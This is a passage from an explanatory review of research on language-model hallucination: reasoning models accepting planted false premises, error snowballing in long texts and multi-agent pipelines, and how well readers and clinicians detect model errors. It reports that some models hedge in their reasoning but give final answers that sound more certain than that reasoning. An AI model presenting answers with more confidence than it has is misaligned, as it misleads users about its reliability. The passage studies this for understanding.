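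In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this using questions about internet technical standards, where the correct answers are on record. They planted about three false statements in each of 863 questions. Only 92 responses met their standard for rejecting the errors.

The model also consistently gave wrong answers to some questions without planted errors. Its reasoning on those questions averaged 37 hedging words such as "perhaps", compared with 17 when it was right. Longer reasoning explains part of the difference, but the rate per 1,000 tokens was also higher, at about 26 compared with 16. The wrong final answers were a third as long as the correct ones, and the researchers describe them as overly confident. Doubt was much less evident in the answers than in the reasoning, which users often skip.

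When the researchers edited false steps in the reasoning, the outcome changed in only 22.5% of cases. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that late steps in a small reasoning model tended to draw on earlier false ones, which may explain why.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured snowballing in longer factual texts by small open models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio was 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model, where 29% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, implying about 50% after an unsupported one. Semantic entropy was also about 30% lower for later false claims in a run than for the first, so a detector could catch the first and still miss the rest.

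This preprint, by a single author at a small company, needs confirmation. Difficult facts may occur next to each other, which would raise the ratio without any snowballing. Chakrabarti only partly allowed for this, by leaving out texts whose claims were all supported or all unsupported. The title is also misleading. On one benchmark, the largest Qwen3 model had the highest ratio of errors at the end of a text to errors at the start, but 75% of its claims were supported, compared with 37% for the smallest model.

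### How well readers judge a model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 122 adults in the United States to estimate the chance that language models' answers were right. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered difficult multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

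Given one right answer and one wrong one, readers rated the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained information about likely errors that was missing from the models' explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the answers too much.

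In a second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. They trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them recognise errors. They rated the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time when they saw only the answer and a statement of certainty. The false details that snowballing adds may therefore also make the first error more believable.

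The researchers then kept only the ratings where the hedge happened to match the model's probability. In those cases, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that always hedged this way, so the benefit in practice is uncertain.

Matching hedges also did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Readers could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know which answer to choose instead. They chose the model's answer in 82% of all responses. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

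The models in this study are now old, and the researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects. The results apply better to a reader with an unfamiliar medical question than to one who reads an obviously false claim, such as that a foot has two eyes.

Experts who check text as part of their work can catch a large share of its errors. *For the record*, a review of software that turns consultations into clinical notes, reports that clinicians' checks reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Clinicians who were present at a consultation can also check the note against their memory of it, which a patient reading a chatbot's answer cannot do.

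*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world trials also edited nearly all of the replies to patients that AI had drafted. The edits show that clinicians read the drafts, but they are weak evidence that clinicians catch false statements, because many of the edits may have concerned tone or length.

### Absurd errors and near misses

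An absurd error about a familiar subject probably does less harm than an equally serious error about an obscure one. Anyone can reject the claim that a foot has two eyes, however confident it sounds. The readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had to judge answers by their wording because they knew little about the subjects themselves.

That protection depends on the reader noticing the error, and even an expert can overlook one that is nearly right. The authors and medical reviewers who missed "basilar ganglia" presumably knew the correct term. As in the trick question about Moses and the ark, the wrong word is close enough to the expected one for the sentence to seem right.

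The error would do no harm if every reader unconsciously replaced "basilar" with "basal", but a later reader might take it literally. A program searching for strokes in the basal ganglia could miss the record, and a hurried doctor could think of the basilar artery instead.

Errors can become harder to detect as other programs process them. *The Hallucination Snowball*, a 2026 paper on models that pass work to one another, followed false figures through four stages, from a raw number to an edited conclusion. GPT-4o's ability to detect them fell by 21 percentage points, and 23.7% of the errors escaped detection. Checks between the stages left far fewer errors than a single check at the end. The detector was a model, so the result may not hold for people, but a human editor who saw only the conclusion would also have no raw number to check.

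Familiarity with a subject does little to help readers spot a false claim about it when the claim is specialised. Patients know where their shoulder blades are, but few could tell that the chatbot in ECRI's example was wrong to recommend placing an electrode on one. Common myths are even harder to catch because readers may already believe them. Someone who thinks cracking knuckles causes arthritis will see nothing wrong when a chatbot says it does.
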